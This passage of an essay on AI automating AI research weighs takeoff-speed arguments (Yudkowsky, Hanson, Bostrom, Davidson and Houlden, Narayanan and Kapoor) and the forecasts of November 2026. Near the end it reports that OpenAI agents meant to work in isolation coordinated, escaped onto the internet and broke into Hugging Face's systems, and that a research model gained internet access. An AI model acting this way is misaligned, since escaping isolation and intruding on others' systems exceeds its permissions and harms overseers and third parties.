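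Anthropic's staff gave a similar figure. In informal polls on the messaging service Slack, they said on average that the best internal model made them about 12 times as fast at their own work. Cotra finds the match surprisingly good, but it is weak confirmation. METR treats the polls, in which people voted with emoji, as very loose evidence, and Cotra's own figure depends on how easily labour can replace experiments. Using the formula that combines the two, with equal weights and no extra compute, a 2.5-fold gain in software progress requires these increases in labour:

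| ρ | Labour needed |
|---|---|
| 0.25 | 5 times |
| 0 | 6 times |
| −0.25 | 8 times |
| −1 | Impossible, because the maximum gain is 2 times |

If METR is right about the pace and about AI's share, the last case, which is the strictest version of the compute bottleneck, begins to look implausible, at least for the amounts of labour and compute Anthropic has now. The other three values give similar answers, so we can't tell from the assessment which of them is right, but they lead to very different results once labour grows a thousandfold.

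Cotra's conclusion is far from what Redwood Research expected. Redwood had doubted that Mythos would bring a fourfold gain, and according to Mowshowitz, its researcher Ryan Greenblatt had predicted that overall progress would speed up by a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3 in 2026. They differ partly because METR's finding describes October and includes newer internal models. METR's estimate may also be too high. Overall progress at 1.3 times the old pace would not surprise METR. In that case, if s is one half, software would be improving 1.6 times as fast, and researchers would need only about 2.6 times the labour (1.6²), before any allowance for ideas getting harder to find.

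### Anthropic's own threshold

Anthropic's safety rules, the Responsible Scaling Policy, include a threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress due to AI". As Cotra describes it, the threshold requires that Anthropic observe or expect overall capabilities to improve at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to the research. The speedup must also plausibly come from automation rather than faster growth in compute or other inputs.

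Anthropic's public risk report of August 2026 described a significant speed-up from AI, "but not yet by a factor of 2". A private version, which METR read, was less definite. According to Brinsa, its central estimate was just under two, and Anthropic thought this more likely to be too high than too low but still considered an overall factor above two plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's leading indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the models of 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but says they may already have crossed the early warning threshold.

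In early November, Anthropic said in the filing for its stock-market listing that it might "imminently" meet the threshold. Cotra argued that it already had, based on METR's evidence. On 10 November, Anthropic amended the filing to say that it had met the threshold. It based this on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, not on what it had observed from current ones.

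The distinction matters because METR's measurement differs from the policy's threshold in two ways. METR compared Anthropic's recent pace with its average pace over 19 months, while the policy refers to the fastest sustained pace. If the fastest pace had been 20% above that average, an acceleration of 1.9 times would be about 1.6 times by the policy's standard (1.9 / 1.2). METR also measured well-specified tasks, while the policy covers capabilities overall. Anthropic could rely on its expectations to apply the threshold without resolving either difference.

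### Does the speed-up extend to work that is hard to check?

Other evidence shows faster progress where computers can check the answers. Epoch AI found an acceleration on three measures of AI capability, all concentrated in programming and mathematics. It did not find one on WeirdML V2, a test in which models have no external tools. Epoch AI suggests this is because recent training hasn't focused on working without tools. But it has only about a year of data from before reasoning models, so it could have missed an acceleration.

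METR's next study, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), looked at public models and included tasks that are harder to check. Its full title adds that AI R&D-relevant capabilities are also getting harder to measure. The study updates METR's time horizon with much longer and more open-ended tasks. Some capabilities are still improving exponentially, but models are weaker at judgement than at coding, according to *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026), which summarises an MIT Technology Review article.

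In one of the new tasks, models had to design AI evaluations that METR's researchers could use, but the researchers considered none of the designs useful. In another, models graded philosophical arguments and did worse than people. Models have improved somewhat at designing evaluations. METR rates newer ones, such as Claude Opus 5.5, as "borderline above the bar", compared with "clearly below the bar" for models a year earlier. Matt Putz, one of the researchers, expects trends in such work to remain difficult to establish.

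Hong's November test of models on Epoch AI's own work gives a better idea of what benchmark scores leave out. None of the models did the work to the standard of an employee. Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra are roughly tied on the Epoch Capabilities Index, but Fable 5.2 scored 17 points higher on this work. Two Claude models analysed a data centre as well as a contractor, but in research tasks the models tended to reuse existing ideas, settle for their first attempt and miss the most important findings. Since models with similar index scores can differ this much in practice, a doubling in the growth of a similar index might correspond to a much smaller or larger change in useful research ability.

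OpenAI has similarly reported that its models do worse on real tasks from its employees than on the easier, more checkable tasks in METR's original set.

These results do not contradict METR's main finding, because a model can speed up research without being able to do a researcher's job. If a person chooses the experiment and interprets the result, a model that only writes the code can still save days. The results matter more for future speedups, because once AI has sped up the coding, choosing what to try takes up a larger share of the remaining time, and further gains depend increasingly on the work that models do worst.

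### What AI researchers expected

Some people inside the companies had anticipated a gradual change of this kind. *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026) reports interviews with 25 researchers, conducted in August and September 2025 and lasting 40 to 60 minutes each. Eleven worked or had worked at leading AI companies, nine were academics, and the others came from non-profits and the rest of the industry. The interviewers asked whether and how AI would automate AI research, what companies would do with such systems, and what risks and rules might follow.

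Seventeen participants described much the same path, in which AI would first make researchers faster, then handle parts of a project under human direction, and finally carry out whole cycles of research alone. METR's account of Anthropic a year later fits somewhere between the first two stages.

The participants accepted that recursive improvement was possible but differed widely on when it might happen, and the academics were more sceptical of explosive growth than the researchers at leading companies. The company researchers may have seen better evidence, but they may also have expected rapid progress before they chose their jobs. Twenty of the 25 participants considered the automation of AI research one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI. That figure can't represent AI researchers as a whole, because Field and colleagues invited 182 people, many of whom had published on the subject,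 and recruited ten of the participants through recommendations and personal contacts.

Participants also disagreed about whether the public would have access to the systems that do this research. Of the 20 who gave a clear answer, ten expected companies to keep them for internal use, four expected a public release, and six thought it would depend on the company or the government. The most common reason given for keeping them internal was that a release would help competitors. Another was that chips serving customers can't also be used for research. One participant guessed that $100,000 of compute might do work that would cost $1 million in researchers' salaries. But a start-up founder argued that companies can't raise the billions of dollars they need every year without products to sell.

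Participants were divided on whether governments should set "red lines" for automated research, but almost all of them favoured requiring more transparency.

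## How quickly could human-level AI become superhuman?

The example researcher would have to become about 200,000 times as productive to meet the strict definition of superintelligence. If its productivity rose in proportion to effective compute, which has grown about tenfold a year, that would take a little over five years. Progress three times as fast would cut the time to under two years, and progress ten times as fast to about six months. These figures ignore the difference between more work and better work, but they give a sense of scale for arguments about takeoff, the passage from human-level to superhuman AI. People disagree about how long a takeoff would last and whether it would happen inside one system or across a whole economy.

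### One system or the whole economy?

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of MIRI, and the economist Robin Hanson argued about how quickly human-level AI could become superhuman in 2008 on Overcoming Bias, a blog they both wrote for, and debated it in person in 2011.

Yudkowsky expects one system to get far ahead of everyone else. Part of his evidence is human evolution. Natural selection took a few million years to turn an ape with a brain about a third the size of ours into an animal that builds cities, and this did not require steadily stronger selection. So, at least over that range, better brains did not become much harder to make. He also points out that people have improved their tools for thousands of years but not their brains, a limit that would not apply to an AI able to rewrite its own design.

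He compares the result to the first nuclear reactor, built in Chicago in 1942. Adding more uranium and graphite had no dramatic effect until each neutron produced slightly more than one successor on average, and then the reaction grew by itself. In the same way, a research team might improve an AI slowly for years, cross a threshold, and have a superhuman system before its rivals could respond.

Hanson argues from economic history. By his estimates, the human economy doubled about every 250,000 years when people lived by hunting, every 900 years under farming, and every 15 years in the industrial era. Growth therefore became about 280 times as fast with farming and another 60 times as fast with industry. Another speedup of that size would shorten the doubling time to between about three weeks and three months. The takeoff he describes is gradual only in that no single system or company gets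 far ahead of the rest.

He expects many organisations to take part because useful innovations are usually small, numerous and easy to copy. A company with a better tool sells it, loses staff to competitors or gives those competitors ideas. One of his examples is Douglas Engelbart's laboratory, which set out in the 1960s to build tools that would help people build better tools. It produced the computer mouse and an early form of hypertext, but it never came close to outgrowing the rest of the computer industry.

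Yudkowsky replied that Engelbart's loop was too weak because Engelbart's tools didn't change the researchers' brains. The same reply applies to the eras of economic growth, which all depended on human brains. Hanson answered that "recursion" isn't new, since the economy has always used its products to make better products. He also preferred theories tested on past cases to one invented for a case nobody has seen. When AlphaGo Zero surpassed centuries of human play in three days, Yudkowsky counted this as evidence for his view. Hanson thought success at one board game was weak evidence about systems that have to be good at everything.

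The AI systems of 2026 partly fit both accounts. One kind of neural network now does mathematics, programming and translation, which supports Yudkowsky's view that a good general method beats a collection of special tools. But the networks needed trillions of tokens of human text, which supports Hanson's long-standing argument that most of intelligence is accumulated content. Hanson has also been right so far that no single developer would pull far ahead, as the best models from Anthropic and OpenAI are roughly tied on the Epoch Capabilities Index.

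A close race doesn't rule out a local takeoff later. Suppose one company is two months ahead when it automates its research, and its progress then becomes ten times as fast. By the time its rival automates its own research, the leader will have made as much progress as it would previously have made in 20 months. Whether that lead lasts depends on how much the rival can copy, buy or steal.

### Bostrom's formula

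In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom put the question of speed into a formula:

rate of change in intelligence = optimisation power / recalcitrance

Optimisation power is the design effort going into the system, weighted by the quality of that effort. Recalcitrance is how much effort each improvement requires. A takeoff is fast if optimisation power is high, recalcitrance is low, or both. Bostrom called a takeoff fast if it takes minutes, hours or days, moderate if it takes months or years, and slow if it takes decades or centuries.

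As the system improves, it contributes to the optimisation power, or effort, applied to improving it. Suppose a company's staff supply 1,000 units of effort and its AI supplies 100. Making the AI ten times as productive raises the total from 1,100 to 2,000, which less than doubles the speed of progress. Another tenfold gain raises the total from 2,000 to 11,000, making progress 5.5 times as fast. Bostrom called the point where the system contributes more than everyone else the crossover. Before the crossover, even large improvements in the AI can have modest effects on the speed of progress.

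If all the effort comes from the system and recalcitrance stays constant, intelligence grows exponentially. If recalcitrance instead grows in proportion to intelligence raised to the power m, the formula becomes the basic growth equation with r = 1 − m, and growth is slower than exponential whenever m is positive.

Recalcitrance can also differ between upgrades. If the first human-level system runs on a small fraction of the world's chips, its owner can rent more of them, so the recalcitrance of adding copies is low until the chips run out. Bostrom thought data might be similarly easy to add, because a machine that learned to read as well as a person could then read everything on the internet. Developers have already trained their models on much of the internet, so that upgrade is mostly no longer available.

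The formula is better for sorting arguments than for making predictions. Thorstad's argument that recalcitrance has been rising, for example, concerns the denominator, while the prospect of millions of AI researchers concerns the numerator. The formula is less useful for prediction because nobody has a unit for recalcitrance, and one can always choose a value afterwards that makes the equation true.

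### Davidson and Houlden's simulation

Davidson and Houlden (2025) make the most detailed attempt to put numbers on such an equation in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* They start with a company that replaces each of its human researchers with 30 equally capable AI systems, each thinking 30 times as fast, which multiplies research labour by 900. The company then gets no more chips, so all further progress has to come from software. They assume that half of recent AI progress came from software and half from computing power.

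Their model needs four inputs. They chose a range for each and ran the simulation many times, drawing different values from those ranges.

| Input | Range | Middle value |
|---|---|---|
| How much faster software improves at first | 2 to 32 times | 8 times |
| Returns ratio, with compute fixed | 0.4 to 3.6 | 1.2 |
| Room for improvement, in years of progress at the recent pace | 6 to 16 | 11 |
| Doublings in pace from doubling the number of researchers | 0.15 to 0.6 | 0.3 |

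The first input is based on surveys of AI researchers and a simple calculation. With the middle value of 0.3 for the last input, having 30 times as many researchers speeds up software progress by a factor of 30^0.3, or 2.8. Making each of them 30 times as fast gives a further factor of 5.5, which is larger because working faster doesn't duplicate work. Together, these changes make progress about 15 times as fast. Davidson and Houlden used 8 as the middle value, partly because less capable systems would already have found some of the easy improvements.

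To estimate the room for improvement, they start with a figure of about 10²⁴ operations for the learning a person's brain does over a lifetime. If training the first automated researcher took 10²⁸ operations, learning as efficiently as a person would be a 10,000-fold improvement. They add another 4 to 10 orders of magnitude for ways to beat human learning, such as better teaching material and algorithms that brains cannot run, but admit that this second part involves a good deal of guesswork.

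They give about a 60% chance that the company would make more than three years of AI progress in less than one year, and about a 20% chance that it would make more than ten. The chances of making that much progress in less than four months are about 40% and 10%. A year of progress here means a year at the recent overall pace, including the part that came from more computing power.

Software supplied only half of past progress, so software that improves eight times as fast produces four years of ordinary progress in one year. That initial jump is enough to produce three years of progress in one, as long as progress doesn't slow down too soon. Ten years of progress in one would require software to improve 20 times as fast on average. In most cases, the pace would have to keep rising after the jump, and software would have to be far from its limits.

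Davidson and Houlden call their work a back-of-the-envelope calculation and don't put much faith in the exact numbers. Their assumption that thought can replace experiments fairly well (ρ = 0) is especially doubtful. If scarce compute caps research at a few times its present pace, the ten-year result is impossible. However, a real company would probably keep adding chips, which would speed up research.

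Even so, the results are less extreme than the older forecasts. Yudkowsky wrote in 2013 of an explosion lasting "months or years, or days or seconds", and Bostrom found a transition of days or weeks plausible. Davidson and Houlden think progress averaged over a year could easily be three times as fast as now and might be ten times as fast, but would not reach 30 times without a fundamentally different approach to AI.

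Three years of progress is also substantial, since that is how long it took to get from GPT-2 to the first ChatGPT. Six years at the recent rate would multiply effective compute by a million. Ryan Greenblatt estimates that this might turn 30,000 expert-level systems, each thinking 30 times as fast as a person, into 30 million much more capable ones thinking 120 times as fast. Their working hours would exceed those in the strict definition of ASI thousands of times over, although the definition also requires success at almost every kind of task.

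### If the world adopts AI slowly

Narayanan and Kapoor (2025), in *AI as Normal Technology*, reject fast takeoff. They compare AI to electricity and the internet, which took decades to change the world. Developers have to turn new methods, such as language models, into products, and businesses then have to adopt the products and reorganise around them. Each stage has its own speed limit. Electric motors, for example, brought factories little benefit until owners redesigned the buildings to make good use of them.

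If the example researcher found a promising drug in a week, a company would still have to test it on patients, regulators would have to approve it and doctors would have to learn when to prescribe it. A superhuman AI could therefore exist for years before most people's lives changed much. This is a strong argument about how fast AI would change society, but takeoff refers to how fast the AI itself improves. *Musings on Recursive Self-Improvement* makes the same distinction.

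Narayanan has since stated the condition more explicitly in a lecture published as *What will be left for us to work on?* (2026). He defends the normal-technology view "unless and until" there is a discontinuity, for example through recursive self-improvement, and he doesn't expect one soon. In September 2026, he argued that even if AI could do every research task that someone can specify, people would still do the hard-to-define work between the tasks, which would limit the pace. He pointed to software engineering, where many teams now have AI write nearly all of their code but still need engineers and deliver new features only moderately faster.

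Genewein and colleagues draw nearly the opposite lesson from technological history. They expect that human-level AI may arrive as a series of steps, with AI bringing about breakthroughs in one field after another, rather than as one great step followed by a period of adjustment. Some of these steps could follow from falling costs alone. At their conservative rate of a fourfold drop each year, a task that needs $1 billion of computing now would cost about $250,000 after six years and less than $1,000 after ten. A laboratory could then routinely do what only the richest companies can do today, even if the best models had stopped improving.

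Growth might also level off between these steps, following a series of S-shaped curves with slower years between bursts of progress. The owner of the example researcher might benefit first from faster chips, then from more copies, and only much later from robots that run its experiments.

Slow adoption probably wouldn't slow capability much during a software explosion lasting a few months, because an AI company's own researchers can use its models without waiting for hospitals or law firms to adopt them. Chan and colleagues cite Anthropic's report that AI completed 26% of the company's research and development work with only high-level supervision in August 2026, up from 1% in March. Few other industries could reorganise themselves that quickly, and the AI industry has unusually good data about its own work.

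Over several years, the speed at which businesses adopt AI matters more. Customers' payments help to fund the next data centres, and investors may stop paying for new ones if businesses are slow to buy. Customers also show developers which tasks their models fail at, and an AI that has to learn about factories or clinics needs someone to give it access. Slow adoption would therefore delay upgrades that depend on chips, sensors and data from the physical world, but would have much less effect on a self-improvement loop that runs inside one company's computers.

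### The forecasts of November 2026

METR's estimate that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before, mostly because of AI, changed several well-known forecasts within two weeks. The AI Futures Project made the largest change. In 2025, the group had published *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI automates its own research and becomes superhuman. In August 2026, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) had reported in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that their forecasts were only slightly shorter than before. Daniel Kokotajlo, who expected the fastest progress, gave even odds that a "superhuman AI researcher" would exist before 2029. This means an AI so good that a company would rather keep it and dismiss all its human researchers than have the world's best researchers and no AI.

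Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) report in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that by 10 November the whole team thought an AI that excels at AI research would probably arrive in 2027. They also gave a 35% to 65% chance that AI better than top experts at virtually every task would arrive before 2028. If both arrived in 2027, less than a year would separate them.

METR's figures implied a 1.7-fold effect of AI, which surprised the team. Even in the model with Kokotajlo's assumptions, the chance of such a large effect by November had been less than 4%. The team then used several methods to estimate when the superhuman researcher would arrive.

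| Method | Estimated arrival |
|---|---|
| Extend the recent trend in AI's research judgement | July or September 2027 |
| Extend the trend in how much of its research Anthropic has automated | Late 2027 |
| Extend the productivity gains that staff report | Mid-2028 |
| Keep only the simulations that match the 1.7-fold effect | February 2027 |

The first three methods assume that automation causes no further acceleration. The last method includes this acceleration but gives a later date if the simulations must also match a smaller effect in May.

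Paul Christiano, who helped invent the method of training AI on human preferences and recently joined OpenAI's board, was just as alarmed. In Patel's interview *Paul Christiano* (2026), he put the chance of superintelligence within a year at about one in three if developers don't slow down. He was long known for expecting a slow takeoff, which he defined in 2018 as one in which world output doubles over four years before it first doubles in a single year. World output has not come close to doubling in four years, so if AI doubled it within the single year 2028, that would break the pattern he once expected.

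Others changed their forecasts less. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel had argued for more than a year that models were held back by their inability to learn on the job, but in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (2026) he defends his new expectation of superintelligence by 2030. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Mowshowitz (2026) puts the probability of a superhuman researcher in 2027 at somewhat below 50%. He thinks some people are overreacting and others should have changed their minds months earlier, when the companies described what was happening.

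Many of the forecasts rely on the same heavily redacted METR report, so they are not fully independent. If the true pace were only 1.3 times the old one, and AI's share of the increase were unchanged, AI would have multiplied the pace by about 1.2 instead of 1.7, and the case for 2027 would be much weaker.

Faster AI progress today also doesn't show how fast a takeoff would be. In *Updates from METR report*, Davidson (2026) expects companies to automate AI research much sooner than he did before, but he is only moderately more confident that progress will keep accelerating afterwards. He concluded from METR's report that better models add far more research labour than he had thought. He learned less about whether that labour can overcome a shortage of computing power, because the shortage might appear only when research is several times as fast as today. He thinks either outcome is still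 possible, which seems right, because the evidence comes from a company that has doubled its pace but has not yet reached the speeds at which computing power might hold it back.

Some forecasters remained sceptical. Ege Erdil, now a researcher at Google DeepMind, gives a 10% to 20% chance of a software-only explosion within three years, according to Patel's *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (2026). Kokotajlo, his opponent in that conversation, gives more than 50%. Erdil doubts that a fixed stock of chips and real-world data could support improvement over many factors of ten. His middle estimate for the automation of all work is 2040.

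Naam (2026) argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that the forecasts overestimate present models. He finds that extrapolations from benchmarks give lengths for the tasks AI can complete 80% of the time that are 33 times those OpenAI measured on its own staff's work and 41 times those at Google, and that the gap is growing. This is a good reason to distrust forecasts that extend benchmark trends to year-long projects. It is a weaker objection to METR's estimate of the pace at Anthropic, since AI can speed up researchers while handling only short pieces of their work. But METR's estimate also relies on well-specified tasks, so Naam's figures make it less certain that general research ability has improved as quickly.

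### Slowing down on purpose

Most of these forecasts are conditional. Lifland and colleagues assume no substantial deliberate slowdown, Christiano's one-in-three chance applies only if developers don't hold back, and the simulation by Davidson and Houlden leaves out any time people might take to understand or test the new systems. A decision to wait could therefore make progress slower than all three predict, even if their reasoning is sound.

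OpenAI made two such decisions in 2026. In August it announced a two-week pause in some of its reinforcement learning. It then stopped training and evaluating its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October, after a research model gained limited access to the internet. *Managing frontier AI risk*, the company's account of its new safety measures, says that a model now needs a review before it moves from research to use by staff.

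The pauses were too short to change a forecast by more than weeks. A permanent review could matter more, because it would lengthen every round of self-improvement. If each new model had to wait two weeks for approval, a company could complete at most 26 rounds a year, however fast its researchers were. Pauses would also have a larger effect during an intelligence explosion. By Davidson and Houlden's measure, software has recently taken about three months to double, so an 11-day pause loses about an eighth of a doubling. If progress were eight times as fast, the same pause would lose a whole doubling.

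That makes a pause more useful and harder to agree to. A company that stopped for a month in the middle of an intelligence explosion might lose its lead for good. Christiano adds that thieves could take the model's weights or the methods used to train it, and the company's restraint would then achieve little. In the same Patel interview, he argues that companies should stop improving their algorithms now, while stopping is a smaller sacrifice, and wait until they can protect their secrets. Lifland and colleagues want an industry-wide pause followed by an international agreement. Erdil thinks it is too early to pause. But Patel reports that Erdil and Kokotajlo agree that the United States should stop antagonising China if it may later need a treaty.

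The effect of a pause also depends on what it covers. If companies stopped training large models for a year but kept buying chips at the recent rate, they would have about 2.5 times as many when they resumed. In Bostrom's terms, recalcitrance would have fallen during the pause, and companies could quickly make up part of the lost progress. Pausing research on algorithms would avoid some of this, but governments would find such a pause harder to verify than a limit on data centres.

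Governments could instead target the self-improvement loop. Narayanan thinks it would be better to regulate a closed loop, in which AI builds its successors without people, than the amount of compute a company uses. He quotes OpenAI's statement that nobody should pursue fully autonomous self-improvement until it is safe, and that the decision must depend on "informed democratic choices". Chan and colleagues want governments to require reports on automated research and to prepare in advance ways to constrain an intelligence explosion, because one could happen faster than governments normally make policy.

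Developers may also have to slow down for commercial reasons. Chan and colleagues describe an incident in which about 1,200 OpenAI agents that were supposed to work in isolation coordinated with each other, got onto the internet and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. A developer that can't trust its AI researchers has to check their work, and faster chips don't reduce the time people need to do that.

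### What each argument depends on

The table sets out which upgrades each argument needs and which finding would do it the most damage.

| Argument | Upgrades it requires | Finding that would most weaken it |
|---|---|---|
| Yudkowsky: one system runs away from the rest | Self-modification, which then brings speed and copies | Improved systems turn out no better at making further improvements |
| Hanson: very fast growth shared across the economy | Copies, and data and tools that many organisations exchange | One developer's lead keeps growing although rivals can copy and trade |
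| Bostrom: fast if effort outgrows resistance | Any, but especially copies and self-modification | Each gain in ability requires a more than proportionate increase in effort |
| Davidson and Houlden: probably years of progress within one year | Speed, copies and self-modification of software | Useful experiments have to grow with the largest models, and thought can't replace them |
| Narayanan and Kapoor: effects spread over decades | None; adoption limits the benefits of all five | AI research runs without people, and its results spread quickly beyond software |
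| Genewein and colleagues: possibly several large steps | All five, at different times | Progress stops near human level, or one system gains every ability at once |
| Lifland and colleagues: a superhuman AI researcher, probably in 2027 | Self-modification, with copies doing the research | The acceleration at Anthropic was small, or came mostly from something other than AI |
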